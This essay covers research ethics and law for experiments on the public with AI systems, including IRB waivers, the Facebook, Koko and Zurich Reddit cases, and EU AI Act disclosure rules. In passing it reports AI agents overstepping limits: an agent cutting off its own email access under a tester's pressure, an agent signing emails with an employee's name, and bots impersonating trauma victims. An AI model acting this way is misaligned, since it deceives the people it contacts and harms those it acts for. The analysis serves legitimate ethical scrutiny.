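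Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month information campaign on television and radio. OpenAI said it would appeal. The fine shows how one regulator interpreted the law, but the courts may not accept that interpretation.

### Who is missing from the data

The two-tier system also makes the sample less representative, which defaults are meant to prevent. Suppose consumers account for 600 of every 1,000 agent sessions and businesses for the other 400. The agent fails in 2% of consumer sessions and 10% of business sessions, perhaps because businesses give it longer jobs. Its overall failure rate is 5.2%, but a company that looks only at consumer data will measure 2%.

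If a few businesses opt in, the company can partly correct for this by reweighting the sessions. Suppose businesses supply 5% of the logged sessions but make up 40% of real use. Each business session should then get a weight of 8 (0.40/0.05), and each consumer session a weight of about 0.63 (0.60/0.95). This recovers the 5.2% if the businesses that opted in resemble the rest. If no business opts in, the company can't make this correction, because the log contains no business sessions.

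People who opt out leave a similar gap in the data. Someone who uses an agent for legal disputes or medical records has more reason to change the setting than someone who uses it for recipes. The default sample may therefore contain too few conversations where a mistake does the most damage. OpenAI's replay evaluations have the same gap because they exclude everyone who has opted out.

To measure failures, a company could avoid much of the problem by inviting a random selection of users, including businesses, and paying those who agree. With 3,000 independent sessions and a failure rate of 5%, the estimate would usually be within about 0.8 percentage points of the truth. Some people would decline, so the sample wouldn't be perfect, but the company would know how many had declined and could ask them why. This panel would be much too small to train a model with a method like Cursor's.

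## Which research rules apply to experiments on the public?

A university researcher recruiting a panel like this would first have to show an ethics board how they planned to treat the participants. A company can usually start without asking anyone for approval, because US research rules mostly apply to studies that receive public money.

### What an ethics board asks

In the US, the board is usually an institutional review board (IRB), which can approve a study, require changes or stop it. Most boards apply the Common Rule, a set of regulations whose current version appears in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

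The basic requirement is informed consent. The researcher explains what the study is for, what will happen and what could go wrong, and makes clear that people can refuse or leave. A board can waive this requirement. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, from California State University San Marcos, list the four conditions that applied before the 2017 revision:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
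2. The waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare.
3. The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, the researchers give participants more information afterwards, which is usually called debriefing.

Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no greater or more likely than in daily life or a routine examination. The revision added a fifth condition, which requires researchers who want to use identifiable data without consent to show that they couldn't practicably do the study with anonymous data. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, adopted matching conditions for minimal-risk clinical studies in 2023.

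These rules can allow an A/B test without participants' knowledge. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* compared adverts for Covid-19 vaccination on Meta's platform in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin exempted the study and accepted that participants would not be asked for consent, because Meta gave the researchers only totals.

### Why most company tests fall outside

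The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. When Cursor compares two versions of Composer to decide which to release, the test falls outside the rule on both counts, because Cursor funds the test itself and runs it to learn about its own product.

Some rules also cover privately funded research. The FDA's rules cover clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, and Maryland law extends it to privately funded research. But users in an ordinary A/B test on social media rarely even know that they are in an experiment, as *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out.

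Three earlier experiments show what can go wrong in this gap, including one that a university committee had seen in advance.

### Facebook's hidden posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from randomly chosen users' News Feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. One group saw fewer positive posts from friends and another saw fewer negative ones, while control groups had posts hidden at random.

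People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. In the first group, positive words fell by about one per 1,000 words written. Facebook could detect such a small effect only because each group had around 155,000 people.

The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics programme didn't cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. PNAS raised questions about consent and the opportunity to opt out in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, but it didn't retract the paper. Facebook introduced an internal review process later that year.

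The small average effect is some evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If seeing fewer cheerful posts had badly affected one person in 10,000, that would have been about 15 people in the group, and the average would hardly have changed. Asking for consent would have let people with depression stay out.

### Koko's drafted sympathy

Koko is a free mental health service on which users support each other. In a short experiment, helpers could ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to draft a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject, as Gizmodo explains. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the results in January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, where he gave the number of messages as about 30,000. People rated the messages written with GPT-3 significantly higher than those that helpers wrote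 alone, and response times halved.

These ratings are weak evidence that GPT-3 gave better support. Helpers could reject the worst drafts before anyone rated them, and a high rating doesn't show that a distressed person was any better off the next day.

Many critics thought Koko had hidden the AI from the people it was supporting. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that Koko explained the AI to users when they joined, and that each message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) includes an update with his clarifications.

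If Morris is right, the main problem was that Koko was testing an unproven tool on people who had come for help, rather than secrecy. Putting a note on a message isn't the same as asking people whether they want to join a test. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the medical ethicist Art Caplan argued that starting this way would offend practitioners and potential users. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris replied that the study was exempt from informed consent law and that everyone had to consent to use the service. But someone can agree to use a service without agreeing to take part in an experiment. Koko removed the feature, which Morris said had felt inauthentic.

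### Zurich's invented people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

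The researchers also falsely told the model that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, iAfrica reports. In a draft of their findings, they estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. That comparison is rough, because ordinary members choose which posts to answer and may spend much less effort on each.

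The forum has 3.8 million members, and its moderators learned of the study only when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step", according to Ho (2025). The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk.

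The case for secrecy is that people may react to the label "AI" instead of to the argument. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) discusses this problem but advises that researchers need explicit approval from an ethics committee to withhold the use of a language model. Some questions don't require secrecy. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could broaden a discussion even when people knew it was an AI. Their work, which the University of Zurich partly funded, measured the variety of arguments, so it can't replace a study of covert persuasion. Researchers could study covert persuasion with volunteers who know that some comments they read will come from an AI, but not which ones.

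Zurich's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Ethics review can't protect people if researchers are free to ignore it. Reddit banned the accounts and took legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee will be stricter with studies of online communities, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*.

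### Objecting to the test and accepting the change

Companies often change their products without testing the changes first or consulting an ethics board. It would be odd if a company needed permission to try a new version on some users but not to impose it on everyone.

Testing a new version on a fraction of sessions can also be safer than releasing it to everyone. Suppose a new version of a coding agent causes 2 extra failures per 100 sessions. A full release would cause 20,000 extra failures over a million sessions. Testing it first on 10% of those sessions would cause 2,000, and the company would learn that it should stop the rollout.

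*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, reports 16 studies of people's reactions to such choices, with 5,873 participants in total. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on all the doctors' badges, others read that the director put up posters, and a third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one of the two arrangements to see which worked better. People tended to rate the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone.

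One dispute is about what these averages mean. Suppose 20% of people dislike the badges and a different 20% dislike the posters. Each policy has 80% approval, but 40% of people dislike one of the policies in the experiment, even if none of them minds experiments as such. Heck and colleagues, including Meyer, addressed this possibility in 2020 by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. Many people who approved of both policies still disapproved of the experiment.

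Researchers also disagree about how widely the finding applies. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study, ran six variations, and concluded that the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the direct repetition had reproduced the effect perfectly. They also pointed out that the variations changed several things at once, such as asking participants to evaluate several hospitals. The effect therefore seems real in scenarios like the original, but it may depend on how researchers ask the question.

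If people's dislike of experiments is irrational, that defends an A/B test much better than it defends an agent that contacts strangers. Cursor's users will get some version of Composer whether or not Cursor runs a test. Rob Pike would have received no email from AI Village if the project hadn't existed, so the trial created the whole burden on him. The argument also assumes that both options being tested are acceptable for everyone, but few people would accept a policy of having an AI pose as a trauma counsellor to answer every post on r/changemyview.

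### The duty to say "I am an AI"

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these encounters. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that users know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus postponed much of the Act but left this duty largely untouched, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the grace period to 2 December 2026 covers only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

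The European Commission interprets the duty broadly for agents in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will meet must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

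On this reading, an agent would now break the rule if it signed emails to Swedish officials with an employee's name, as Mona did at Andon Labs' café before the duty applied. The email to Pike would meet only half of the Commission's standard, because it identified the sender as an AI but didn't make clear who was responsible.

The notice can come as late as the first interaction. An agent can therefore email a thousand strangers and comply by introducing itself in the first line, when they can no longer refuse the message.

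The Act also makes two exceptions that matter for experiments. The first is for messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent. Adopting the human approval that Willison recommends could therefore remove an operator's legal duty to disclose the AI, but the operator should disclose it anyway. Koko's messages might also have qualified for this exception, since the helpers decided what to send.

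The second exception is for systems that researchers develop and use only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A covert study like Zurich's might therefore not have to disclose its bots under the Act, although it would still have to follow research ethics standards and data protection law. The exception helps companies less, because a café that sells coffee, for example, isn't purely research. The Commission also says that the separate exclusion for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

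### Hiring and dismissal

The AI Act classes software that selects job applicants or decides on dismissals as high-risk. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the Omnibus moved the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to arrange human oversight and inform the people affected. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, such as rejecting a job application.

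The Act also has a rule similar to the academic consent rule. Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of high-risk systems before release, outside a regulator's supervised programme. The provider needs an approved testing plan and, with narrow exceptions, participants' informed consent. These articles were written for systems like Luna, the AI interviewer that selected staff for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco.

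US rules depend more on where the employer is. New York City requires a bias audit and advance notice for certain automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people about any use of AI in hiring or dismissal decisions. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated employment decisions, so an employer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Most private employees in the US can lose their jobs for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the dismissal that Luna recommended for repeated lateness was probably lawful.

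### Who answers for an agent's promises

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that can spend a company's money.

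Ordinary contract law covers many of the other cases. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a company's software can form a contract even if no employee reviewed it. So when an agent orders stock, the company generally has to pay. But a buyer who knows a price is a mistake usually can't enforce it, so the customers who talked Andon Labs' agents into $5 MacBooks and a $1 Cybertruck would have had weak claims.

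Responsibility is less clear when several people or companies contribute to an accident. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash cut off its own email access. Its owner had set it up, a tester had pressed it to act, and companies had supplied the model and the software around it. Shapira and colleagues call on legal scholars to work urgently on who should be responsible in such cases.

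### Three trials under the academic test

The academic conditions can be applied to trials that the Common Rule doesn't cover. The table assumes that both versions of the coding agent have passed the same safety checks and the shop sells ordinary snacks.

| Condition | Silent A/B test of a coding agent | Shop with a notice at the door | Agent that emails strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Not met; the terms of service are too general | Partly met; customers can read the notice and leave | Not met |
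| Minimal risk | Met | Met for customers, less clearly for staff | Met for a harmless email, but not if the agent may deceive or impersonate people |
| No harm to rights or welfare | Probably met | Met for customers | Doubtful, because recipients can't refuse the first message |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Doubtful; the company could ask users in advance | Not met; the shop can ask customers | Met only if the study needs people who aren't expecting an agent |
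| Anonymous data where possible | Met if the company compares totals | Met if it records sales without names | Doubtful; the agent needs names and addresses |
| Information afterwards | Easy to meet | Easy to meet | Possible, but takes more of the recipient's time |

The coding agent comes closest to qualifying for a waiver, but the case is weakened because the company could ask users once, when they open an account, whether they accept unannounced comparisons between versions. Asking wouldn't spoil the test, because users still wouldn't know which version they had. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, but randomly assigning versions among those who agreed would still give a fair comparison.

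The shop doesn't need a waiver for its customers if the notice says that an AI is in charge, what the AI records and who is running the trial. The shop does need a separate agreement with its staff.

The conditions are hardest to meet for the emailing agent, and asking recipients for consent first is awkward because the request is itself an unwanted email. The operator could instead recruit recipients through a public invitation or ask an organisation to circulate one. If the aim is to see how unprepared people react, an ethics board might still waive consent for a few harmless messages that a person has checked. An agent that chooses its own recipients and decides what to tell them would be much harder to justify.

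### Proposals for reviewing agent trials

Some recent proposals would give researchers more options than individual consent or no consent at all. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) includes a flowchart that starts with whether individual consent is possible. If it isn't, researchers can seek consent from a community, publish a notice or ask an independent board for a waiver. The paper also recommends simulating an intervention before trying it on people.

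*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments from the Zurich experiment, also recommends consulting the community. It suggests future guidelines could forbid impersonation in forums meant for debate and require researchers to disclose AI authorship. Those rules would have stopped the Zurich study as designed. Consultation has limits, though, because moderators can't really consent on behalf of a forum's 3.8 million members, even if they can object for them.

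Universities are changing their paperwork more than their standards. Northeastern University introduced a form for studies that use AI systems, but says in *New Form* (2025) that its expectations haven't changed. The University of Michigan changed its ethics application in May 2026. Its list of the kinds of AI that researchers may use includes agents that take several steps with outside tools. In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues propose a three-stage framework for reviewing AI research on people.

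None of this helps much if the company running the trial never applies to a board. *LLMs beyond the lab* recommends regulation and better moral education for people who conduct AI research in the real world. Education might persuade a careful company, but only regulation would change the behaviour of one that sees no problem. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* goes further and treats the release of generative AI itself as unregulated experimentation. That seems too broad a basis for ethics review, since it would cover almost every software update. A narrower rule could require review when an agent contacts people who haven't chosen to deal with it, or when a trial deliberately hides the AI.

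Small teams may have trouble finding a reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) was an independently funded study of how people control an AI assistant, and its researchers had no access to an ethics board. They still obtained informed consent, published their exclusion criteria in advance and paid each participant $10 for about 11 minutes. A company with far more money could do the same, and could also pay an independent board to review its plan, as drug companies do.

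Reviewers can also catch side effects that the researchers didn't plan to study. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and introduced faults to see how they would react. Peer reviewers then prompted the researchers to check every outgoing network connection, and they found no unauthorised contact with third parties. The check was useful, but it came after the experiment, whereas an ethics board would have asked beforehand whom the agents could reach.
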